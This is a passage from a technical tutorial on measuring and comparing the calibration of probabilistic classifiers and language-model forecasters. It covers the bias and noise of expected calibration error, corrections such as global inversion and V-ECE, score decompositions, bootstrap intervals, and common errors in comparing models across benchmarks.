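| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.0500 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |

The criterion cannot detect intervals that are too short or too long, because the difference is the squared error of the mean, whatever the width. If the mean is right, intervals twenty times as wide pass just as well. This is unavoidable because the criterion uses one outcome per case, and such data cannot distinguish the coin-toss world from the mixed one.

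This affects how to read Hoarau's experiments, which estimate the gap between the two sides by grouping cases whose ensemble members make similar predictions. On simulated data with two overlapping classes, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfect. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the worst of the methods that the criterion suits, though its error fell from 0.07 with 10 training cases to 0.007 with more than 50. On CIFAR-10, split into ten tasks that each separate one class from the rest, two dropout methods did well. Bayesian logistic regression had an error near zero on nine tasks and 0.24 on the tenth, recognising trucks, where its ordinary calibration error was also large (0.19).

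The random forest's error on CIFAR-10 was about 0.04. If wrong means alone caused this error, the means would typically be off by 0.2, but the forest's ordinary calibration error was at most 0.04. The grouping probably explains much of the difference. Hoarau's estimate averages each member's predictions over a group before measuring how much the members disagree, which cancels disagreements that vary from case to case. The reported variance is calculated case by case, so it includes them. The estimate and the reported variance can therefore differ even when every mean is right.

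The criterion is stricter than ordinary calibration because it compares cases with the same whole posterior, not just the same posterior mean. Suppose that, in the previous section's example, the patients with diabetes had short intervals and the others had long ones. The two groups' errors cancel on the ordinary reliability curve, but separate curves for short and long intervals would reveal them without requiring a new metric. If the posterior means are right, cases with the same mean should have the same event rate, whatever the length of their intervals.

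## Measuring miscalibration with one number

People often want to reduce a reliability diagram to a single number, for example to monitor a model from month to month. The usual choice is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency. With a few hundred cases, ECE can be mostly noise. Statisticians have proposed several corrections to ECE, and an alternative that splits a proper score into parts, one of which measures miscalibration.

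### The expected calibration error

Sort n held-out cases into bins by predicted probability, which for a Bayesian model is the posterior mean. If bin b holds n_b cases with an average prediction p̄_b and an event frequency ȳ_b, then

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |ȳ_b − p̄_b|.

This estimates the true calibration error, the average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal over all the model's predictions.

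The ten cases from the section on drawing the curve fall into five equal-width bins, two per bin, when cases on an edge go in the bin above. The gaps in the five bins are 0.075, 0.25, 0.025, 0.15 and 0.10. Because each bin holds the same number of cases, ECE is the plain average of these gaps, 0.12.

### Why a calibrated model scores above zero

If a model is calibrated, each bin's gap is just noise, as likely to be positive as negative. ECE takes absolute values, so the noise adds up instead of cancelling.

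The size of the effect follows from the error of a binomial proportion. If m cases each have a true risk p, their event frequency has a standard deviation of

σ = √(p(1 − p)/m).

For a normal distribution, the mean absolute error is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. With ten cases and a risk of 0.5, this gives 0.126, close to the exact binomial value of 0.123.

Now suppose the predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are ten bins. Each bin holds about n/10 cases, and the average of √(p(1 − p)) over the whole range is π/8, or 0.393. The expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is therefore about

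0.80 × 0.393 × √(10/n) = 0.313 × √(10/n).

| Test cases | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |

With 1,000 cases, a calibrated classifier will usually have an ECE between 0.016 and 0.047, so a reported ECE of 0.03 is no evidence of miscalibration. Its expected ECE increases with the number of bins, rising to 0.038 for the same 1,000 cases with 15 bins, a common choice in machine learning.

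The noise in ECE is smaller when events are rare, but it can still be large relative to the risks. If 1,000 patients all have a risk of about 0.02, ten equal-count bins give an expected ECE of 0.011 from noise alone, more than half the risk.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because the absolute value folds the negative half of the error distribution onto the positive half. Folding matters only when the true gap is small compared with its standard error. For a bin of 100 cases with an event frequency near 0.5, where σ is 0.05, their formula gives these averages:

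| True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 |

The bias is therefore largest for the best models. Sadatsafavi and colleagues show this with a model they fitted to 8,830 patients from the GUSTO-I heart attack data. They measured its integrated calibration index (ICI), the average absolute gap between a smoothed calibration curve and the diagonal. The same model averaged an ICI of 0.0130 with 500 test patients and 0.0044 with 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.0120 with 500 patients. For the same reason, a small subgroup of patients will tend to look worse calibrated than a large one even if the model is equally well calibrated for both.

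A small ECE is also hard to tell from zero. In simulations from *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020), detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, a test could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

ECE can also be too low, because gaps inside a wide bin can cancel. The earlier bin, with predictions of 0.42 and 0.58 and an event rate of 0.50 for both, adds nothing to ECE.

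Gaps cancel within a bin only when they have opposite signs, so cancellation affects only the bins in which the calibration curve crosses the diagonal. Suppose an overconfident model has evenly spread predictions p and a true event rate of 0.25 + 0.5p. Its true calibration error is 0.125. With unlimited data, five equal-width bins give 0.120, because gaps cancel only in the middle bin, while a single bin gives zero. For a smooth curve that crosses the diagonal once or twice, cancellation is therefore a minor problem with ten or more bins, and noise is usually the larger error. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the sample size.

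### Tiny changes in the predictions

In the ten-case data, lowering the predictions of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 by 0.0001 moves each into the bin below and raises ECE from 0.12 to 0.20.

Better binning cannot fully solve this, because the true calibration error can also jump after a tiny change in the predictions. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for every case, and half the cases have the event. The model is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose the events occur in exactly the cases with some marker, and a new version of the model predicts 0.501 for those cases and 0.499 for the rest. The event rate is 100% at 0.501 and zero at 0.499, so the true calibration error is now 0.499. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, so they separate the two groups and give 0.499. Fifteen equal-width bins put all the cases in one bin and give zero.

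The large error is correct by definition, but it is misleading if the aim is to measure how far the predictions are from calibrated ones, because moving each prediction by 0.001 would restore calibration.

### Subtracting the noise

Noise adds σ² to the expected squared gap, so the analyst can correct for it by estimating σ² in each bin and subtracting it. In the 20-patient bin from the section on bands, the average prediction was 0.80 and 13 patients had the event. The squared gap is 0.0225 and the estimated variance is 0.65 × 0.35/19 = 0.0120, which leaves 0.0105. The bin with 130 events in 200 cases has the same squared gap, but its estimated variance is only 0.0011, which leaves 0.0214. If a bin's squared gap is smaller than its estimated variance, the result is negative. The analyst should keep negative values when averaging, because clipping them to zero brings back the bias.

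Absolute gaps have no exact correction, only approximate ones. The expected value of any statistic computed from a binomial count is a polynomial in the true risk p, but |p − 0.80| is not a polynomial because it has a corner at 0.80. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes estimating the bias and subtracting it. The plug-in version calculates how much noise would inflate the gap if the observed gap were the true one, then subtracts that amount. When the true gap is near zero, the observed gap is usually too large, so this method subtracts too little.

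Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead propose an inversion, which finds the true gap that would produce the observed gap on average. Suppose a bin has an observed gap of 0.045 and a σ of 0.05. The plug-in correction gives 0.035 and the inversion gives 0.026. A calibrated bin with this σ has an average observed gap of 0.040, so the inversion gives zero for any observed gap below that. They prefer a version called global inversion, which shrinks all the gaps along the curve by the same factor.

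In their simulations with perfectly calibrated models, global inversion cut the average ICI from 0.0245 to 0.0083 with one common smoother. For miscalibrated models, it reduced the bias but hardly changed the typical error with that smoother, and it raised the typical error by about 10% with another. In the heart attack data with 500 test patients, it cut the ICI from 0.0130 to 0.0067, still above the 0.0039 it gave with 32,000. Global inversion assumes that the smoother is nearly unbiased and gives accurate standard errors, and that the true gaps have the same pattern as the observed ones, only smaller.

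Roelofs and colleagues compared two other repairs on data simulated to imitate ten image classifiers. Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned measure. Their rising-curve rule for the number of bins, described in the section on drawing the curve, had the least bias overall. This rule assumes that the true curve never falls. The debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models, so the choice depends on how well calibrated one expects the model to be.

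### Smoothing instead of binning

A kernel-smoothed error replaces the bins with the weighted averages described in the section on drawing the curve. Cases can no longer move between bins, so a tiny change in the predictions has only a tiny effect on the error. In the example with predictions of 0.499 and 0.501, a bandwidth of 0.05 gives a smoothed event rate near 0.5 for both groups and an error near zero.

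Smoothing assumes that the calibration curve changes little within one bandwidth, and the result depends on the bandwidth. Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE chooses the bandwidth automatically. It measures a smoothed quantity related to the distance from the nearest calibrated predictions, so its value may differ from ECE. Smoothing also does not remove the folding bias, as the ICI of the heart attack model shows.

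A bandwidth rule that works on one kind of data can fail on another. Roelofs and colleagues found that one kernel method had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models, but much more bias than the other methods for realistic ones.

### V-ECE

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid folding by using different cases to find the direction of a gap and to measure its size. For two classes, the steps are:

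1. Divide the test cases into five parts.
2. Use four parts to fit a recalibration function, which maps each prediction to a corrected one.
3. For each case in the fifth part, record the outcome minus the prediction if the function raises the prediction, and the prediction minus the outcome if the function lowers it.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the records.

A record's expected value is the true gap if the function moves the prediction in the right direction, and minus the gap if it moves it in the wrong direction. The expected value of the average therefore cannot exceed the true calibration error, however bad the function is. Berta and colleagues call the estimator variational because the true error is the maximum of this expected value over all possible recalibration functions.

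Suppose 200 cases have a prediction of 0.80 and a true risk of 0.65, and another 200 have a prediction of 0.30 and a true risk of 0.30. The true calibration error is 0.075, because half the cases are off by 0.15. With one bin per group, ECE averages about 0.088, because sampling noise in the calibrated group counts as error. V-ECE almost always lowers the 0.80, and the calibrated group adds zero on average, so V-ECE averages about 0.075.

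For absolute gaps, the recalibration function only has to get the direction of the correction right, so a crude function can be enough. For squared gaps, it also has to get the size right. The default function in V-ECE applies temperature scaling and then corrects the result with a few small decision trees.

To test V-ECE, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers on real tables of data. They fitted a separate model to estimate each classifier's calibration curve, treated that curve as the truth, and drew new outcomes from it. The results depended on the type of error:

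- For absolute gaps with two classes, a variant of V-ECE with a simpler recalibration function was slightly more accurate than the default. The default tied with ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins, and it beat eleven other estimators, including smooth ECE.
- For squared gaps with two classes, the default was significantly more accurate than 14 of the other estimators, including the debiased one, and tied with one variant of itself.
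- With three or more classes, the default was the most accurate of five estimators on all three measures.

For absolute gaps with two classes, most of the estimators that fit and measure on the same cases were above the true value in 69% to 98% of the data sets, while the V-ECE variants were above it in 13% to 34%. V-ECE tends to be too low instead. Its median estimate was 84% of the true value for absolute gaps with two classes but only 37% for squared gaps. A V-ECE near zero is therefore weak evidence of calibration, particularly with squared gaps.

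With two classes, V-ECE's main advantage over equal-count bins is that it errs in a safer direction, not that it is more accurate. In-sample estimators were also better at ranking eight models by their absolute error. V-ECE is most useful with several classes, where binning the whole probability vector needs far too much data. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, as two numbers that add up to the total.

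### Splitting a proper score

A different approach starts with a proper score and asks how much of it is due to miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues do this with the isotonic curve. They compute three average scores on the same cases:

- S, the score of the original predictions.
- S_C, the score after replacing each prediction with the height of the isotonic curve.
- S_R, the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall event frequency.

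The score then splits exactly:

S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is how much recalibration would improve the score, and discrimination is how much the recalibrated predictions improve the score over always predicting the base rate. Neither can be negative, and neither requires choosing bins.

For the ten cases, the Brier score of the predictions is 1.58/10 = 0.158. The isotonic values are 0 for the first two cases, 1/3 for the next three, 1/2 for the next two and 1 for the last three. Their squared errors add up to 2/3 in the second block and 1/2 in the third, and the other blocks have none, so S_C is 1.167/10 = 0.117. Five of the ten cases are events, so S_R is 0.25. This gives

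0.158 = 0.041 − 0.133 + 0.250.

The same curve also splits the log loss of 0.472 into a miscalibration of 0.142, a discrimination of 0.364 and an uncertainty of 0.693.

The average squared distance between the isotonic curve and the predictions accounts for only 0.016 of the 0.041. The other 0.025 comes from cases that the model ranked in the wrong order. The model gave the event a probability of 0.20 and the non-events probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, and replacing all three predictions with 1/3 improves the score.

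If the true curve falls, the isotonic version understates miscalibration, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes. The earlier model that predicted 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for three groups of 100 patients with event rates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.230. Its isotonic curve is flat at 0.30, so the miscalibration is 0.020 and the discrimination is zero. With each group's own event rate, the miscalibration is 0.027 and the discrimination is 0.007. The isotonic split therefore lowers both terms by 0.007, although the model does separate the groups, in reverse order.

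### Why the miscalibration term is also too high

The isotonic curve is fitted to the same outcomes it is scored on, so it fits them better than even perfectly calibrated predictions do. If 20 patients all have a predicted and true risk of 0.80, the curve's value at 0.80 is the fraction of them who had the outcome. The miscalibration term is the squared gap between that fraction and 0.80, which averages 0.16/20 = 0.008 instead of zero. With a single patient, the term averages 0.16 and equals the whole Brier score.

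The discrimination term is too high by the same amount, because both terms subtract the same S_C. Their difference is therefore unaffected.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) reduces this overfitting by replacing the isotonic curve with a straight line fitted by regression. For the ten cases, the line is 0.014 + 1.033p, very close to the diagonal.

| Recalibration | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
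|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic curve | 0.041 | 0.133 | 0.250 |
| Straight line | 0.001 | 0.093 | 0.250 |

Both rows add up to 0.158, but in the line's row almost none of that is miscalibration. Ten cases are too few to show which row is nearer the truth. The line can miss an S-shaped curve because it assumes that any miscalibration is roughly linear.

Its main advantage is that Dimitriadis and Puke can derive the sampling distribution of the terms, and so test whether two forecasts differ in calibration or in discrimination. In surveys of US inflation, professional forecasters and consumers were similarly calibrated, but the professionals' discrimination was significantly better. A test on the overall scores typically finds no significant difference.

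Resin's 2026 results show why the miscalibration and discrimination terms should be reported together. Resin recalibrated seven image classifiers by binning each class separately, without rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the average miscalibration term fell to a seventh of its original value. But the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%, because binning destroyed much of the discrimination. A smoothed isotonic curve with rescaling gave the best Brier score and preserved the discrimination. Resin leaves the bias of the isotonic terms to future work.

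*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides a score into miscalibration, the grouping loss from the section on reading the diagram, and the uncertainty that remains when all the features are known. In its example, half the cases have a risk of 0.9 and half have 0.1, but the model predicts 0.5 for everyone. The Brier score is 0.25, made up of 0 for miscalibration, 0.16 for grouping loss and 0.09 for remaining uncertainty. Recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration, which is already zero. A model that used the features could remove the grouping loss, but no model based on the same features could remove the remaining 0.09.

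### Putting an interval on the number

Bootstrapping an interval for ECE, as for a confidence band, adds the same bias a second time. The observed frequencies scatter around the true ones, and the resampled frequencies scatter around the observed ones. For a calibrated model, this doubles the variance of each gap, so the resampled ECE is about √2 times as large on average. With 1,000 evenly spread predictions and ten bins, the original ECE averages 0.031 and the resampled values average 0.044. The true value is zero, but the interval will practically never contain it, because a resampled ECE is zero only if every gap is exactly zero.

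A Bayesian interval can have the same flaw. If one draws each bin's event frequency from its Beta posterior and computes ECE for each draw, the drawn frequencies also scatter around estimates that are already noisy.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying a bias correction such as global inversion within each resample. The corrected value can be exactly zero, so if at least 2.5% of the resamples give zero, the 95% interval includes zero. Sadatsafavi and colleagues have not yet tested the coverage of these intervals.

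*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) recommends refitting the recalibration curve in every resample if the analyst fitted it to the test data, so that the interval for the miscalibration term reflects the curve's uncertainty. The interval is still too high, however, because each refitted curve overfits its resample. If the curve came from separate data, it should stay fixed across resamples.

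In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) derive an interval for the squared version of ECE without resampling. They start from a debiased estimate, whose error shrinks faster as the sample grows for a calibrated model than for a miscalibrated one, and their method allows for both cases. A simpler problem shows why the rates differ. If an average X of n observations has mean θ and variance 1/n, the error of X² as an estimate of θ² shrinks like 1/n when θ is zero but only like 1/√n otherwise. The interval never includes negative values, and it includes zero when the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated model. Taking square roots of its ends gives an interval on the scale of ordinary probabilities.

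In their experiments, bootstrap intervals covered the true value too rarely, especially when the calibration error was small. Their interval was shorter than those from two other general-purpose methods. It relies on a smooth calibration curve, predictions that cover the whole range, and a number of bins that grows with the sample. Its guarantee holds only for large samples.

To check only whether a number could be due to chance, it is simpler to redraw the outcomes as for a consistency band and recompute the number each time. This works for ECE, the ICI, V-ECE and the miscalibration term because the redrawn values contain the same bias as the original. For example, in a single bin of 20 patients with a predicted probability of 0.80, an observed frequency of 0.65 gives a miscalibration term of 0.0225. If the predictions are calibrated, a term at least that large occurs about 16% of the time,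 when there are 13 or fewer events or at least 19.

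## Comparing the calibration of several models

People often measure calibration to choose between models, such as two clinical risk scores or a dozen language models. A comparison can mislead even when each model's figures are correct. Seven errors are common, and readers can check for signs of most of them.

### Ranking by calibration error and accuracy alone

The first section described how Chidambaram and Ge made an image classifier look almost perfectly calibrated by giving every prediction the same confidence. They also fitted the standard corrections to 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on another 40,000. One of these corrections, histogram binning, replaces each probability with the event frequency in its bin.

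| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.1% | 9.42 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.59 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 5.06 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 4.53 | infinite | 0.241 |
| One constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant has the lowest calibration error and ties for the highest accuracy, but it has the worst Brier score of the five. Temperature scaling is best on both proper scores. Histogram binning and isotonic regression have an infinite log loss because they give some correct classes a probability of exactly zero.

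The constant's log loss follows from its accuracy alone. The top class gets probability 0.8514, and the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.1486, or about 0.00015 each. The loss is 0.161 when the top class is correct and 8.81 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.8514 × 0.161 + 0.1486 × 8.81 = 1.45. The log loss reflects the fact that the constant doesn't distinguish hard photographs from easy ones.

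A results table that reports accuracy and calibration error but no proper score is the sign of this error. Chidambaram and Ge found such tables in several influential papers, including one on mixup and two on ensembles. They do not dispute those papers' findings, but they urge new work to report log loss or the Brier score as well. If a system returns only an answer and a confidence, the AUC for separating its right answers from its wrong ones can also reveal that the confidence is constant, since the AUC is then 0.5.

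### Different test cases, sample sizes or bins

Calibration errors from different papers are rarely comparable. As the previous section showed, ECE depends on the number of test cases and bins. With the same bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE about three times as high on 500 cases as on 5,000. Proper scores have a similar problem, because they depend on how common the event is. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate has a Brier score of 0.25 when half the cases are events and 0.09 when a tenth are.

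*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three language models with the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and shows how much the choice of cases can matter. On all 568 questions, Claude had a Brier score of 0.161 and the other two models had 0.183 and 0.182. On a "clean" subset of 414 questions, Claude had 0.212 and the others had 0.242 and 0.248. Claude was the best model on both sets, but its score on the clean set was worse than the other models' scores on the full set.

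These figures also imply scores of about 0.02 for Claude and one other model, and below 0.01 for the third, on the 154 questions outside the clean subset. The community forecast scored about 0.04. The models' scores are low enough to suggest they already knew many of the answers.

Missing answers can unintentionally make the test sets differ between models. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) gives a model a Brier score of 0.25 when it declines to forecast, the same score as a forecast of 0.5. But it computes ECE only over the forecasts each model submitted, so a model that declined the hardest questions would have its ECE measured on an easier set.

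Each model should also have the same information, or the report should say that it does not. In Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark that Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a separate search agent collects news and market prices, and every model receives the same material, so the scores measure forecasting separately from searching. In *Do Your Own Research*, each model searches for itself with the same tools and search budget, which is also fair, but the scores then measure both skills together.

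Evaluators can avoid this error by scoring every model on the same cases with the same bins, and by treating missing answers the same way in every measure. A quick check is to compare the uncertainty term from the score decomposition, which depends only on the outcomes and so should be identical for all the models.

### Different kinds of calibration

With three or more classes, a classifier's calibration error can depend on how the error is defined. On the forty-case data set in the first section, the class-by-class error is zero but the top-label error is 0.025.

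Class-by-class and top-label calibration errors also have different scales. If the class-by-class error averages the gaps over all K classes, as is common, it cannot exceed 2/K, which is 0.002 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. A class-by-class error of 0.001 for a new model and a top-label error of 0.09 for an old one therefore don't show that the new model is better calibrated.

Yes-or-no questions allow a similar mix-up between the probability of "yes" and a model's confidence in its own answer. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five language models 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. The prompt asked for an answer and the probability that the answer is "yes". Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the prompt, since it answered "no" 191 times and gave a number below 0.5 in 177 cases. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number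 below 0.5 only once. It almost certainly reported its confidence in its own answer, so "no" with 0.95 meant a 5% chance of "yes".

Nel scored every number as a probability of "yes". In the published reliability data for GPT-5.2, the column labelled "accuracy" adds up to 121 cases, which is the number of questions that resolved "yes", whereas the model answered 196 questions correctly.

The published calibration errors are 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and 0.120 for Claude, and Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. A fairer comparison is each model's average confidence in its own answer minus its accuracy, which can be calculated from the paper's other figures. This gap is 14.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 4.5 for Claude. GPT-5.2 is still more overconfident, but the evidence that extended reasoning worsens calibration is much weaker than the published errors suggest. GPT-5.2's Brier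 score of 0.433 is misleading for the same reason, because even a proper score is unreliable when it is computed from the wrong input. Counting how often a model's answer contradicts its stated probability would have caught the problem.

### Recalibrating only some of the models

In the ImageNet table, a single temperature removed most of the calibration error. If a paper compares a new network with a fitted temperature to an old one without, a gap of that size may come entirely from the temperature. The same applies to a deep ensemble, which tends to be underconfident until its averaged predictions are recalibrated.

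A fair comparison requires recalibrating every model by the same method on the same held-out cases, or recalibrating none. Reporting both is better, because the uncorrected results describe the models as people would receive them, and the corrected results show how each could perform after a simple correction.

Recalibration should not be fitted on the classifier's training data. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* explains that most modern classifiers already look well calibrated on their training data, so a correction fitted there would do little for new cases. Recalibration should not be fitted on the test data either, because a curve fitted to the test outcomes improves the score of even a perfect forecast, as the previous section showed.

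This free gain shrinks as the test set grows. Suppose every case has the same true probability p, and the forecasts differ from p by tiny random amounts. Fitting an isotonic curve to the n test outcomes then lowers the Brier score by an average of

p(1 − p) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n.

With p = 0.5, this gain from overfitting is 0.013 for 100 cases and 0.0002 for 10,000. Fitting a single temperature overfits much less because it is only one parameter.

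### Judging each model by its own band

Checking whether each model's reliability curve stays inside its own band can favor the model with the vaguer posterior, because its band is wider. Suppose models A and B both predict 0.80 for the same 200 patients, and 140 of them (70%) have the event. The posterior standard deviation of the probability is 0.01 in model A and 0.05 in model B, and each posterior draw gives all the patients the same probability. With posterior predictive draws, the 95% band runs from about 0.74 to 0.86 for model A and from about 0.69 to 0.91 for model B. The observed 0.70 is outside model A's band and inside model B's, although the predictions and outcomes are identical.

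Independent redrawing gives both models the same band, and both fail.

Even with the same kind of band, one model can pass and another fail when their errors are nearly equal. If 148 of the 200 patients had the event, a prediction of 0.80 would fall just outside its band and a prediction of 0.79 would pass, though their errors are 0.06 and 0.05. Comparing two models requires an interval for the difference between their calibration errors.

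### Ignoring that the models saw the same cases

Some cases are hard for all the models and raise every model's score. Subtracting one model's score from another's on each case removes this shared variation. For model A, the table uses the ten cases from the section on drawing the curve, and it adds an invented model B.

| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
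| Model A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A's squared error minus B's | −0.008 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.110 | 0.050 | 0.013 | −0.008 |

The Brier scores are 0.158 for model A and 0.111 for model B, so the average difference is 0.047. The paired bootstrap, which *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) sets out for accuracy, works the same way for the Brier score:

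1. Draw ten cases from the ten, with replacement.
2. Average the differences for the drawn cases. Both models are therefore scored on the same draw.
3. Repeat, perhaps 2,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages.

The interval for the difference is about 0.02 to 0.08, which excludes zero, although the models' separate intervals, roughly 0.04 to 0.28 and 0.02 to 0.20, mostly overlap. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval for the difference of about −0.10 to 0.20, five times as wide. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) notes of its own results that a difference can be significant even when the separate intervals overlap.

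Bayesian software usually compares models with leave-one-out log scores instead. Suorsa and Vehtari add up the case-by-case differences and compute the standard error of the total as the square root of n times the variance of the differences. They regard two models as indistinguishable if the total is less than two standard errors from zero. The models must predict the same quantity on the same scale. In Suorsa and Vehtari's example, measuring survival times in months instead of days shifted the log scores of an otherwise identical model.

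Ten cases are too few to trust either method, and a larger test set can have the same weakness if the models differ on only a few cases. *Lost in the Request* (2026) warns that the bootstrap then treats a few differences in the same direction as a stable average. Suppose two models answer 300 questions and differ in correctness on only four, with the same model right each time. About 1.8% of resamples contain none of the four, so the bootstrap gives a two-sided p-value of 0.036. The exact McNemar test gives 0.125, the probability that four fair coins all land the same way.

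Resampling should draw whole units of the data, such as the hospitals in an earlier example. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) collected five forecasts per question from each language model. They resampled whole questions, keeping all five forecasts together because they share one outcome.

Differences in calibration error are harder to test than differences in scores, and Lane notes that such tests are much less common. The noise in ECE depends on the predictions, so it does not cancel when two models are compared. In bins of 100 cases, a perfectly calibrated model has an average gap of 0.040 per bin if its predictions are near 0.5, but 0.017 if they are near 0.05 and 0.95. The report can therefore print each measured ECE beside the average ECE from redrawn outcomes, which the previous section described.

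Many comparisons omit this step. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for language models, bootstraps its other measures with matched resamples but reports no uncertainty for its 15-bin calibration error.

### Calibration that does not carry over

The model that is better calibrated in one population can be worse calibrated in another. In the example from the section on reading the diagram, the disease is rarer at the clinic than at the hospital that developed the models, so a risk of 0.50 at the hospital becomes 0.33 at the clinic. Suppose model A predicts 0.50 for these patients and model B predicts 0.33. Model A is then better calibrated at the hospital and model B at the clinic. If both models rank patients in the same order, their AUCs are equal in both places.

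*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* notes that calibration seems more sensitive than discrimination to differences between the development data and the data in use. A ranking by calibration error on a single test set can therefore easily change on other data, particularly if the test set was randomly held out from the same dataset used for training. Test sets from later dates and other places are better, with results reported separately for each, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over sites. If a model ranks cases well everywhere but its predicted probabilities are too high or too low overall at one site, re-estimating the intercept there may be enough.

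For the results to carry over, language models must also be tested on questions whose answers they could not have learned in training. Nel used only questions that resolved after every model's stated knowledge cutoff. Prophet Arena goes further and collects its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

### Four rain forecasts for Niamey

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid most of these errors in the 2020 preprint of the CORP paper, which compares four forecasts of rain in Niamey on 86 of the 92 days from July to September 2016. The raw ensemble forecast is the share of model runs that produced rain, and the corrected ensemble adjusts that share statistically. The other two are climatology, which is a reference forecast, and a purely statistical logistic forecast.

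| | Raw ensemble | Climatology | Corrected ensemble | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.266 | 0.234 | 0.232 | 0.206 |
| Miscalibration | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Discrimination | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| Uncertainty | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.244 |

All four forecasts have the same uncertainty term, which confirms that the outcomes were the same for each. The isotonic curve requires no choice of bins, each forecast has a reliability diagram with the same kind of band, and the proper score is reported with its components. The raw ensemble comes from one of the world's leading weather models, yet it did worse than a constant forecast of the overall rain frequency, which would score 0.244.

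The table does not give intervals for the differences, but a rough calculation shows which ones 86 days can support. For one day, the difference between two squared errors is

(p₁ − y)² − (p₂ − y)² = (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂ − 2y).

When both forecasts are near 0.5, the last factor is about 1 or −1, so the difference in score varies from day to day by about as much as the two forecasts differ. If they typically differ by 0.2, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√86, or 0.022. The gap of 0.002 between climatology and the corrected ensemble is about a tenth of that, which is too small to rank them. The gap of 0.060 between the raw ensemble and the logistic forecast is 2.8 standard errors. If those two typically differ by 0.3, it is only 1.9, and correlated weather on consecutive days would weaken the evidence further. The logistic forecast is probably better, but one rainy season is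 too little data to be sure.

The miscalibration terms distinguish the forecasts even less clearly. By the formula for the free gain, a calibrated forecast that hardly varied would have an average miscalibration of 0.014 on 86 days. The values of 0.017, 0.018 and 0.022 are close to that, so they give no reason to prefer any of those three forecasts. Only the raw ensemble's 0.066 is well above it.

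### A comparison of fifteen language models

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-choice questions. Each model gave an answer and the probability that its answer was right. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without being there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. One human volunteer answered the same questions. These are some of the results:

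| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

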